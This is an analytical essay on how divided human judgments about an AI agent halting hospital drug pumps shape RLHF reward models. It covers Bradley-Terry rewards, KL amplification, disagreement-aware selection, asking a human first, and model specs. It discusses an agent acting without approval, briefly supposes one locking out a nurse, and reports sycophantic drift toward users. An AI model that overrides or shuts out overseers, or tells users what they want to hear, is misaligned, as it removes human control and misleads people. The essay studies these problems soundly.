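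Bigman and Gray tested the effect of competence by asking 201 people whether a doctor or a computer should decide on the risky surgery. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. When the computer had a 95% success rate, 72% did. Evidence that the computer was better therefore turned near-consensus against it into division, and the variance rose from 0.07 to 0.20. But when other participants rated just one decider, a 95% success rate made no detectable difference. An AI's record may therefore matter much more when raters choose between an agent and a nurse than when they score the agent alone.

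If the form omits the agent's record, raters have to guess how often the agent is right. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) found that doubts about an AI's competence and its ability to explain itself partly account for harsher judgments of AI doctors. In experiments with 5,837 participants in total, people approved less of withdrawing life support from an unconscious patient when the doctor was an AI than when the doctor was human. The gap disappeared when the doctor kept life support going. Stopping norepinephrine is much more like withdrawing life support than continuing it, so raters might judge the pump agent more harshly than a human for halting the pumps, but not for letting them run.

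Most people want a human to make the final decision, but they disagree about whether a machine should be involved. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the surgery. Four chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone, and 64 the doctor with the computer's advice. In an emergency with no doctor available, the 96 who wanted a doctor to decide couldn't have what they chose. Limiting the machine to advice may not satisfy everyone who distrusts it, because Laakasuo and colleagues found the same gap in approval when the AI only made a recommendation.

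None of these experiments features an AI agent that shuts down equipment without approval or reports wrongdoing to outsiders. The nearest evidence is about robot nurses. According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human nurse medicating a patient by force but not a robot doing so, yet they accept either one disobeying an order that would violate the patient's autonomy. They may object to a machine overriding a patient rather than to a machine acting without permission. Raters could easily disagree about which of these the pump agent is doing, since it would protect the patients from a fault but also stop drugs they never asked it to stop.

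Some people also refuse to blame a machine. In the first experiment by Malle and Scheutz, 17% rejected the idea that an artificial agent could act wrongly, and 36% rejected blaming one. When the third experiment included pictures, 45% refused to blame the AI and 26% refused to blame the robots. Refusers often set the blame scale to zero, which changes both the average and the spread. Suppose 65% of raters give the pump agent an average of 40 out of 100 for blame, with a standard deviation of 25, and the other 35% give it zero because they think blaming software makes no sense. The average falls to 26 and the standard deviation rises to 28. Nearly half of the variance then comes from disagreement about whether software can be blamed, and a developer could mistake the zeros for approval of the halt.

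Someone who won't blame the agent may blame the hospital or the developer instead. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found that when people blamed one party more, they blamed the other less, whether it was a human or a machine. A form that covers only the agent would miss this. Raters are also likely to have lasting differences in whether they see a machine as a moral agent. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026), which covers 36 studies, concludes that this perception depends on the machine's appearance and behaviour, but also on characteristics of the people themselves, such as age.

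Chen and Xie suggest two reasons why mentioning the engineers made people stricter. One is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing rule. A nurse who halts the pumps decides once, while a developer who trains an agent to halt them may be deciding for every hospital that installs it. The other reason is that people object to handing such decisions to a machine at all. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

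Repetition also changes how errors are distributed. Suppose that on any night each of 100 wards has a 1% chance of a wrongful halt. If nurses make these mistakes independently, about one ward is affected each night, and more than five almost never are. If all the wards run the same software and a flaw triggers everywhere at once, 99 nights in 100 pass without a mistake, and on the other night all 100 wards lose their pumps. Both cases average one ward a night, so raters who care only about expected deaths will see no difference, but those who especially fear a catastrophe will object to the software. Others may favour it because it treats every patient alike, whoever is on duty. An error on one ward could also damage trust in unrelated systems if people judge all AIs for the actions of one, as the subtitle of *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes.

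### Low and high stakes on the ward

These four sources of disagreement probably don't all grow with the stakes. The table gives predictions for the pump case, not findings.

| What raters may disagree about | One patient may get a rash | Forty patients may die |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A false alarm costs little, so guesses about reliability hardly matter | Guesses about reliability decide which choice seems likely to kill fewer people |
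| Authority | Most raters may let the hospital delegate the decision | Some will want a human to decide however good the agent is |
| Who answers for it | There is little blame to assign | Raters may blame the agent, the hospital or the developer |
| Repetition | A trivial harm adds up across thousands of wards | A shared flaw could kill on many wards at once |

If these predictions are right, raters would judge an AI and a nurse similarly when only a rash is at stake, unless they think about repetition. They would have more to disagree about when lives are at stake. But if a mistake would be deadly enough, nearly everyone might insist that a human decide, and raters could then agree more about the AI than about the nurse.

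Urgency complicates judgments of an AI in a way it doesn't for a human. A nurse who had ninety seconds can say there was no time to think. The agent also had only ninety seconds, but Chen and Xie point out that its designers had time, resources and foresight. A rater may accept the excuse if they think of the agent as a member of staff, but may reject it if they think of the agent as a product.

Several experiments vary both the actor and the outcome, but varying the outcome isn't the same as varying the stakes. Outcomes depend partly on luck, and forty patients can be in equal danger whether or not any of them dies. Raters who learn the outcome also have information the agent lacked. Bigman and Gray compared a missile strike that killed four children with one that killed its intended target and caused only minor injuries, and people preferred the human officer by a similar margin in both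 cases. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) reports that people blamed a robot less when harm occurred than when it didn't, while in *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025), people held a robot described as having a mind more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones.

None of these studies varies the stakes or urgency for both a human and an AI actor. Adding a nurse as a second actor to the experiment with 24 scenarios would do that, but it would need a large sample. If each rater judges one case, it would take about 6,900 people in four groups to detect that the standard deviation rises 10% more with the stakes for the AI than for the nurse. That is twice as many people per group as it takes to detect a simple 10% rise.

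## What training does with a divided set of judgments

A developer who trains the pump agent on raters' answers has to turn those answers into numbers. The standard formula depends on how many raters took each side, but not on how many patients could die.

### From a vote to a reward

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choices between pairs. It gives each output a score, r, and sets the chance that a rater prefers A to B at

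1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A, and the chance approaches 100% as A's lead in score grows. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the raters' answers as closely as possible. If a share p of raters prefers A, the best fit gives A a lead of ln(p / (1 − p)).

Suppose 90 of 100 raters want the agent to halt a pump that may be giving one patient a rash. The lead for halting is ln(90/10), or 2.20. If only 55 of 100 want it to halt the pumps when forty lives are at risk, the lead is ln(55/45), or 0.20. The agent therefore gets eleven times as much reward for the popular choice about the rash, though a mistake about the forty patients would be far worse.

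This matters most if the agent hasn't learned to tell the two cases apart. Suppose the 55 had wanted the agent to wait for a nurse. An agent that treated both cases the same way would lose 0.20 by halting the forty patients' pumps and gain 2.20 by halting the other one, so training would favour halting in both cases.

High stakes alone don't weaken the training signal. If nearly everyone condemns an act, such as helping a child trafficker, the judgments favor refusing by a wide margin.

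### What a narrow vote leaves out

A lead of 0.20 can come from 100 raters who hardly mind either way and each choose the halt 55% of the time, or from 55 raters who always favour the halt and 45 who always oppose it. The votes are the same, so the reward model gets the same lead. But if the agent halted, nearly half of the second group would think it had done something seriously wrong, while hardly anyone in the first group would object to either action. Real panels are probably a mixture of the two, since about 40% of the spread on the divisive kidney questions came from people contradicting themselves.

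Votes also leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose each of 100 raters has a personal Bradley-Terry score for each action. Sixty raters score halting 2 points higher than waiting, so they choose it 88% of the time. The other forty score waiting 6 points higher, so they almost never choose halting. Halting wins 53% of the votes, and the reward model scores it 0.12 points higher than waiting. But when the raters' own scores are averaged, waiting is ahead by 1.2 points.

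Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) raise this problem for preference training in general in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They argue that when users differ, it isn't clear that standard methods satisfy them even on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* replies that the most extreme losses come from a mismatch between the outputs raters compare and the outputs the model tends to produce, rather than from a flaw in RLHF itself. That makes the worst case less worrying, but a yes/no vote still doesn't record how strongly a rater feels.

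The example assumes that people who feel strongly answer more consistently. But someone can also be consistent about a preference they barely care about, so consistency is only a rough guide to how strongly people feel.

### How 55% becomes 88%

In the last step of RLHF, the developer trains the agent to score higher, with a penalty that keeps it close to the reference model, which is the agent as it was before this step. A number, b, sets the strength of the penalty. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the known result that, if training works perfectly, the probability of each output is proportional to its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/b), where r is the output's score.

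With two possible actions, this raises the odds of the vote to the power 1/b. If the reference model was equally likely to halt or wait and b is 0.1, a 55% majority for halting gives the agent odds of (55/45)¹⁰, or 7.4 to 1, so it halts 88% of the time.

| Raters who favour halting | Reward lead | Agent halts, b = 1 | Agent halts, b = 0.1 | Agent halts, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
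| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The agent matches the raters only when b is 1 and the reference model has no leaning of its own. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the penalty is weak, the training objective itself tends to favor a single kind of answer, and that at a value such as 0.001 there is effectively only one. On this account, the loss of variety is a sign that training has successfully optimized the objective.

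When the vote is very close, the agent's behaviour may depend mainly on what the reference model learned before anyone asked the raters. If the reference model halts the pumps only 5% of the time and b is 0.1, a 55% majority raises that to 28%, so the agent usually waits even though most raters wanted it to halt. A 60% majority raises it to 75%. An exact tie leaves it at 5%, whatever the value of b.

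Xiao and colleagues had two small, older reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, write pairs of responses to the same prompt, and compared the probabilities each model gave the two responses. One response was often vastly more probable than the other, perhaps because the two differed in length. The reward models' preferences between the same responses were much more even.

These formulas describe the result that training moves toward, and developers often stop before reaching it. The value of b is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Xiao and colleagues point out that reward models are usually imperfect, and that b can help correct their scores.

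Amplification isn't always bad, either. If 55% of people voted to halt forty pumps, few would want an agent that halted them at random 55% of the time. A hospital can plan around an agent that always does the same thing in the same situation. The drawback is that the agent acts almost as decisively on a vote of 55 to 45 as on one of 90 to 10, so a nurse watching it can't tell whether people were closely divided or mostly agreed.

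### Majority labels, averages and deleted cases

The reward model described so far learns from every rater's answer. Developers often combine the answers before training, and each method treats contested cases differently.

Majority labels record a 55 to 45 vote and a 90 to 10 vote identically, as "halt". If the model sees only that label for a case, the formula lets the lead keep growing until training stops. Small panels can also get the majority wrong. If 55% of all potential raters favour the halt, a random panel of three will have a majority against it 43% of the time, compared with 3% of the time if 90% favour it. So if contested cases are disproportionately high-stakes, the labels for grave cases will be the most likely to misstate what most people think, and nothing in the labels will show that they are less reliable.

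Averaging scores keeps some information about strength of feeling. Suppose 55 raters give halting a 5 and 45 give it a 1, averaging 3.2. If half of each group gives waiting a 3 and the other half a 4, waiting wins with an average of 3.5, although 55 raters scored halting higher. In high-stakes cases, averaging therefore tends to favour whatever nobody strongly opposes. Such a compromise may be sensible when the agent can page a nurse, but in other cases it may suit no one. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging their psychiatrists' scores would erase the coherent clinical philosophies behind them.

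Dropping contested cases from training removes the guidance on them altogether. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 cases, 100 are high-stakes, and raters disagree on 40 of those and 90 of the others. Dropping every disputed case cuts the high-stakes share from 10% to 7%, and the 60 high-stakes cases that remain all have an answer that nearly everyone accepts. The agent would then face the pump case with only its existing habits and what it learned from emergencies in which the right action was obvious.

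Developers use these methods. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe majority voting as standard and report that the original release of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of preferences between AI responses, excluded examples with high disagreement. They obtained the individual ratings for HelpSteer2 and a second dataset, MultiPref. By their definition, which ignores mild differences, annotators disagreed on 24% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref.

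Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B, which gave contested pairs larger leads than the near-zero ones the Bradley-Terry arithmetic predicts. One model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined labels to predict scores out of 5, put the two responses 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed which was better, and 0.86 apart when most called it a tie. For contested pairs the gap was 1.22, about halfway between, and for pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses it was 1.34. Training on every individual label made the models less decisive overall, but they still treated contested pairs much like agreed ones.

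A likely reason is that a reward model seldom gets enough judgments of the same pair to learn how people divided over it, so it has to generalise from features such as length or tone. Training then amplifies its errors in the same way. One of the Bradley-Terry models gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.66, even on pairs that most annotators called ties. If a pair is scored at 0.66, b is 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the agent would choose the higher-scored response 99.9% of the time.

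The theory predicts too weak a signal in contested cases, while these experiments found one that was too strong. Either could happen in the pump case, depending on how many similar cases the reward model has seen. But Zhang and colleagues' annotators mostly disagreed about length, formatting and vague requests. Only about 5% of the disagreements the researchers examined were over whether the AI should comply or refuse.

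### Keeping the disagreement in

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of combining ratings by training models on each combined set. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated AI responses to gender-related prompts, with about three raters for each of 1,761 responses. Raters disagreed on the toxicity score for roughly 85% of the responses. The researchers then trained seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model. The middle column below is estimated from the paper's totals.

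| What the training data kept | Ratings left, roughly | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| The average rating | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, but averaging did almost as well, and an average doesn't record whether anyone disagreed. The benefit may instead come from keeping the strength of the ratings, which majority voting discards. With three raters and a five-point scale, there will often be no majority, so it isn't surprising that majority voting did little better than one rater.

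The poor result for unanimous ratings is also hard to interpret, because that method kept only about a twentieth of the data. And the experiment measured toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, rather than whether a model reflects its raters' views. A method could make a model less toxic without making it better at recognising a contested case.

### How trained models answer contested dilemmas

Finished models tend to be more decisive than people when people disagree. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from the same Reddit forum that Chen and colleagues used, with an average of 32 human judgments each. They asked each model about a dilemma once for every human judgment on it, then compared the share of model answers that found the behaviour acceptable with the share of human judgments that did. The models included GPT-4o-mini,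 o1, o3-mini, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and Llama 3 70B, all well behind the leading models of late 2026.

The models' judgments were close to people's when at least 90% of people agreed. On the most evenly divided dilemmas, the share of the GPT models' answers that gave a particular verdict differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. If people split roughly in half, a model would have given the same verdict in roughly 80% to 90% of its answers. With so few judgments per dilemma, chance would produce a gap of nearly 10 points even for a model that matched people perfectly, so most of the gap reflects a real difference.

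Developers and users can also make a model more decisive after training by lowering its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks among possible answers. At a temperature of 0, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer. GPT-4o-mini's average gap over all the dilemmas rose from 0.25 at a temperature of 1 to 0.34 at a temperature of 0. So a model may have kept some trace of the minority view that its users never see.

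In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 14 life-and-death choices between two patients. They repeated each choice 60 times and compared the answers with those from earlier human studies. People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time.

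The researchers also used the kidney questions from Boerstler and colleagues. The models agreed with people on the questions where nearly everyone chose the same patient. On several of the divisive questions, most models preferred the patient most people had rejected, and amplifying a human majority can't explain that. The models seem to have given more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to time spent waiting.

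When people could flip a coin instead of choosing, they often did. The models rarely flipped, and they rarely chose alternatives such as "I need more information" when the researchers offered those instead of the coin. Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests in a university news article that people may flip "because they don't want to accept agency" (Fetzer, 2026, *Who gets the kidney?*). If so, some of their indecision reflects reluctance to take responsibility, and a model that never flips a coin isn't necessarily failing to detect a close call.

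It is also debatable whether one model should vary as much as a crowd. One person's answers to a repeated question vary less than a crowd's, though the kidney studies found that people still change their answers to divisive questions. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital using one system would repeatedly get answers from that system, so the system's distribution of answers is the one that matters to patients.

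*Dropouts in Confidence* (Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence of 32 open models from the probabilities they assigned to each option in self-driving-car dilemmas. The models came from families such as Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, and the largest had 70 billion parameters. Confidence depended more on the model than on the subject of the dilemma. People strongly favour saving more lives but are unsure whether a car should swerve or stay on course, while most of the models were about equally confident on both questions. Such a model's confidence is therefore not a reliable guide to whether people would disagree.

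Kwon and colleagues also switched off a random 10% of the models' attention weights, which control how much each word affects the processing of the others. This moved 24 of the 32 models closer to average human preferences. The models' average uncertainty about each answer hardly changed, but the variation from one answer to another increased, even though Kwon and colleagues present the result as a benefit of making models less confident. Average human preferences are also moderate partly because people disagree, so adding noise to a model with extreme preferences could bring it closer to the average without improving its judgment.

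None of these three studies compared the models with earlier versions not yet trained on human preferences. The models' decisiveness fits the amplification account, but it could also come from their initial training text or other stages of training.

### Harm in high-stakes cases

No study seems to have trained a model on divided judgments about a high-stakes case and then checked whether the model acted harmfully. Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists disagreed about replies to suicidal users, but they didn't train a model on the scores. Ali and colleagues trained models, but on ratings of ordinary chatbot replies.

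The closest evidence comes from another part of the kidney study. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on 3,960 choices by 132 people, who could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. Before this training, none of the models expressed indecision. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

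That may be partly because human hesitation is hard to predict. Simple statistical models trained on the same choices predicted them about as accurately as the best language model did. The researchers trained the language models to imitate people's choices directly, without a reward model, so the result doesn't test amplification. The study also didn't affect any real patient's treatment.

Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on the same pump cases, changing only the raters' split and the number of lives at risk. The test might not need much data, since Jafari and colleagues cite evidence that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. If the Bradley-Terry account is right, a copy trained on a 55 to 45 vote should halt the pumps equally often whether one patient may get a rash or forty may die.

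## Choosing a training target when the stakes are high and raters are split

No one has run that test yet, but developers still have to decide what an agent should learn when raters split 55 to 45. They have at least six options. Most of the evidence on these options comes from chatbots, so applying it to an agent that can stop forty patients' drugs takes some inference.

### Copying the split

A developer could train the agent so that its answers split the same way people's do, which researchers call distributional pluralism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) defines this as matching how often a model gives each response to how often a stated group of people gives it. An agent trained this way would halt the pumps in 55% of identical emergencies and let them run in the other 45%.

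The minority of raters would then get its way 45% of the time instead of never. This is less fair than it sounds because, unlike a lottery for the last hospital bed, it gives a chance to the raters rather than to the patients whose lives are at stake.

Randomising also produces more mistakes. If there is a 55% chance that halting is right, an agent that always halts is right 55% of the time, while one that halts at random 55% of the time is right in only 50.5% of cases (0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45). The random agent would also copy the raters' inconsistency.

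A good overall match can hide large errors about particular groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group choose option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall figure of 50%. If the groups were patients and nurses, a developer who scored the model only on the overall figure would not see that it had misjudged both.

Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining people's judgments can be useful when a system must choose an action. Reproducing the split among raters makes more sense for a model meant to predict how people would vote. A hospital could use accurate predictions to find contested cases before its agent encounters them.

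### Laying out both sides

An agent that advises someone can present the range of defensible views people hold on an issue instead of choosing one, which is called Overton pluralism. With an hour left, the agent could tell a nurse that the readings suggest a dosing fault, that stopping the pumps would protect most patients but endanger those on norepinephrine, and that people disagree about which risk to take. If only ninety seconds remain, the nurse has no time to weigh this, and the pumps will either keep running or stop.

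There isn't much evidence on how well models do this. Of the 29 studies that met Wu and Bodhwani's criteria, only four dealt with Overton pluralism. Models can also lose this pluralism in conversation. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that models trained on human preferences tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. Such a model can express every view across all its users while each user hears only their own. In a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both models tended to move toward the user's position on contested questions and scored poorly on whether they had a principled reason for doing so.

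If a nurse leans toward letting the pumps run, an agreeable agent may stop arguing for halting them when the nurse most needs to hear that argument. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to point out conflicts between values and to change position only for principled reasons. As they acknowledge, someone then has to decide which reasons qualify, and people disagree about that too.

### Penalising contested outputs

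A developer could instead steer the model away from answers that divide people. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, do this without retraining the model, though a developer could use the same calculation as a reward in training. It works as follows:

1. The model writes several candidate answers to a prompt.
2. Raters, or a stand-in for them, give each candidate several scores, R.
3. The method calculates a cautious value for each candidate, V = −(1/β) × ln(average of exp(−βR)). Low scores affect V more than high ones do, and a larger β makes it more cautious.
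4. It subtracts V from the ordinary average score to get the "risk premium". This is zero when all the scores are the same and grows as they spread out.
5. It picks the candidate with the highest V. The developer can also exclude candidates whose premium is above a set budget, or subtract a multiple of the premium from V.

Suppose 55 raters give halting a 5 and 45 give it a 2, while half give waiting a 3 and half give it a 4. Halting has the higher average, 3.65 against 3.5. But with β set to 1, V is 2.74 for halting and 3.38 for waiting, so the agent waits. The risk premium is 0.91 for halting and 0.12 for waiting.

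A variant, DARC-ε, picks the candidate with the least disagreement among those whose V is close to the best. Zou and colleagues had several people rate the chosen answers to a set of chatbot test questions. The baseline in the table picks the answer with the highest estimated average score.

| | All prompts: baseline | All prompts: DARC-ε | Most disputed fifth: baseline | Most disputed fifth: DARC-ε |
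|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 7.56 | 8.08 | 7.62 | 8.34 |
| Average disagreement (σ) | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Average score on the worst tenth of prompts | 6.73 | 7.62 | 6.10 | 7.60 |

Disagreement on the most disputed prompts would probably fall somewhat with any replacement answer, because these are the prompts where the baseline's answer looked most contested. But five other selection methods left disagreement on those prompts between 0.81 and 1.13, so DARC-ε seems to have a real advantage.

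Surprisingly, a method designed to reduce disagreement also raised the average score, which the baseline was already meant to maximise. The most likely explanation is that the estimated scores contain errors. A single very high estimate may be a mistake, but an answer whose scores are consistently good is probably a good answer.

Developers rarely have a panel of people to score every candidate, so the method estimates disagreement by rewording each answer, scoring all the versions with a reward model, and measuring how much the scores vary. This estimate had a rank correlation of 0.65 with disagreement among people, or 0.41 after accounting for the answers' average score and length. That is good enough to flag chatbot answers for a person to check. But the estimate could easily miss moral disagreement, because a reward model might give every wording of "halt the pumps" the same score even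 when people are deeply divided over it.

For an agent, the bigger problem is whether raters also disagree about doing nothing. In the example above, nobody gave waiting less than a 3. If the 45 raters who dislike halting instead gave waiting a 5, and the 55 who favour halting gave it a 2, V for waiting would fall to 2.56 and the agent would halt, even though the ratings of halting hadn't changed. A developer who collects ratings only of actions and treats inaction as neutral would therefore build in a preference for waiting that most of these raters would reject.

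Setting a budget for the risk premium doesn't help either. If the developer sets it at 0.5, halting (0.91) and waiting (0.79) both exceed it. When no candidate meets the budget, DARC goes back to considering all of them, so the budget has no effect when every available action is contested, which is most likely in a high-stakes dilemma.

### Asking a human first

Whether an agent facing a contested decision should ask someone depends on how uncertain the decision is and how much harm the delay would do.

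Let p be the chance that halting is right, and suppose that a wrong halt and a wrong wait each cause 10 units of harm on the hospital's scale. Halting without asking has an expected harm of 10(1 − p), and waiting without asking has an expected harm of 10p. If a nurse would always give the right answer, the only harm from asking comes from the delay. Asking is therefore better if the delay causes less harm than the smaller of 10(1 − p) and 10p. When p is 0.55, these are 4.5 and 5.5, so asking is better as long as the delay causes less than 4.5 units of harm.

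Urgency increases the expected harm from waiting for a reply. The pumps keep running while the agent waits, so waiting does harm if halting was right and the nurse answers too late. If the chance of a late answer is q, the expected harm is 10pq. With an hour to spare, q might be 0.02, and the expected harm is 0.11. With ninety seconds left and the nurse on another ward, q might be 0.9, and the expected harm is 4.95. That is more than the 4.5 the agent would risk by halting at once, so halting is better than asking.

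| Chance that halting is right | Most that delay can cost | Lowest chance of a timely answer at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.5 | 18% |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 57% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 89% |

When the decision is nearly even, asking the nurse is worthwhile even if the reply will probably come too late, because the agent's own guess is worth so little. The agent can page the nurse at once and act in the last few seconds if nobody has replied. This avoids much of the conflict between asking and acting, but someone still has to choose what the agent does when no reply comes.

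Nurses also make mistakes. If the nurse would be wrong 20% of the time, asking adds another 2 to the expected loss, so at p = 0.55 it is worthwhile only if the delay adds no more than 2.5. A nurse who has only seconds to answer might be wrong more often. Frequent pages would also take nurses away from other patients.

Setting p at 0.55 because 55% of raters approved of the halt confuses the chance that halting is right with the share of people who think so. The two can differ widely even if raters disagree only about a fact, such as whether the dosing fault is real. Suppose that both answers were equally likely beforehand, and that each of 100 raters judges independently and is right 60% of the time. A vote of 55 to 45 then puts the odds that halting is right at (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so p is 0.98. If each rater is right only 51% of the time, p is 0.60. If they all relied on the same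 misleading reading, the hundred votes would provide little more evidence than one.

If the raters disagree about values, the majority isn't obviously more likely to be right. A developer could still argue for using 0.55, for example because the agent should act on behalf of a randomly chosen rater. But then a nurse's answer is one more opinion, unless the hospital has given that nurse the authority to decide.

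The rule also assumes that agents can recognise when to ask. In the kidney study, models rarely chose "I need more information" when that option was available. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that it can be unclear whether developers test for this ability. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, covers avoiding destructive actions on data but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

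### Rules written beforehand

An agent with ninety seconds to act can't consult anyone, but its developer and the hospital had months to decide what it should do. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how they want their general-purpose models to behave.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules. They think rules make most sense when errors would be serious enough that predictability becomes critical, when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would leave a model open to manipulation. All three plausibly apply to the pumps. The danger of manipulation matters most for claims of urgency. If an agent will halt the pumps without permission whenever it believes there are ninety seconds left, anyone who wants them stopped only has to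 convince it of that.

Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* says the company reserves the constitution's absolute prohibitions, or "hard constraints", for especially high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in, such as giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. It also warns that rigid rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Halting a pump doesn't belong among the hard constraints, because it is sometimes right.

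Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other values, even when it is confident in its own reasoning. They mean that it shouldn't actively undermine people with the proper authority to check or stop it. An agent that locked out a nurse trying to restart the pumps would clearly violate this. Halting the pumps might not, since the agent could halt them and leave the nurse in full control of what happens next.

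OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which compares the new version with the old one, reports that a model should point out consequences a person may have overlooked, but shouldn't replace the person's decision with its own prediction of what they would want. The model should also treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. For example, an agent that suspected the forty patients were simulated would still have to act as if they could die.

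According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also loosened one safeguard. Only OpenAI could previously change the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects, but users can now explicitly override it. The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) gave incorrect medication doses as an example of a mistake in carrying out a task, and recommended controlling side effects as one way to reduce the damage.

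These principles conflict in the pump case, where minimising harm may favour the halt but leaving decisions to people favours waiting. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) argues that general principles always leave raters room to choose. For example, when a user complains of tiredness and poor concentration, the reply a rater prefers will depend on whether they care most about accuracy, sending the user to a doctor, or calming the user down. The paper found that raters in two public datasets of human preferences had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily.

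Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. Legal precedents develop gradually, so there is time to review and correct them. A rater only picks the better output, without recording why, and a deployed model can then repeat that choice across millions of conversations. The comparison suggests that adding broad principles won't settle a case like the pumps, because raters would still have to rank the principles and would probably split as before.

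A rule that settles the case has to be much more specific. The hospital might write, "Halt any pump delivering more than twice the prescribed dose if no clinician responds within sixty seconds, but never stop norepinephrine." As with a triage protocol, the hospital weighs the risks before anyone is in danger. But the rule can fail a patient in a case nobody anticipated, since an agent following it would let a fatal overdose of norepinephrine continue.

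Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may fall short of its constitution.

### Considered judgments and response times

Developers could also try to collect better judgments by giving raters more information, removing time limits, and asking for each judgment again on another day. If 40% of the variance in a set of ratings comes from inconsistency, averaging three answers from each rater would reduce the total variance by about 27%.

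It is reasonable to expect considered judgments to be less noisy than quick ones, but there is less reason to expect them to be wiser. No study seems to have compared models trained on the two kinds of judgment. Extra time hasn't had a consistent effect on people's moral choices, and discussion made the mock juries' awards less predictable.

Developers can also learn more from quick judgments by recording how long each one took. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, in which raters with stronger preferences decide sooner. In the earlier panel, sixty raters mildly preferred halting and forty strongly preferred waiting, so halting won the vote but waiting had the higher average. Under the model, the sixty would take about 2.3 times as long to answer as the forty, so response times would indicate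 the strength of preference that the votes leave out.

The method recovers the average preference by counting each vote for halting as +1 and each vote for waiting as −1, multiplying each vote by a weight that depends on its response time, and averaging the results. Echenique and colleagues prove that exactly one smooth weighting recovers this average for every possible mix of raters, provided their assumptions hold. Their formula gives fast answers far more weight than slow ones, and very slow answers almost none. If a rater with no preference would take eight seconds on average, an answer given in four seconds counts about six times as much as one given in eight, and one given in two seconds counts about nineteen times as much.

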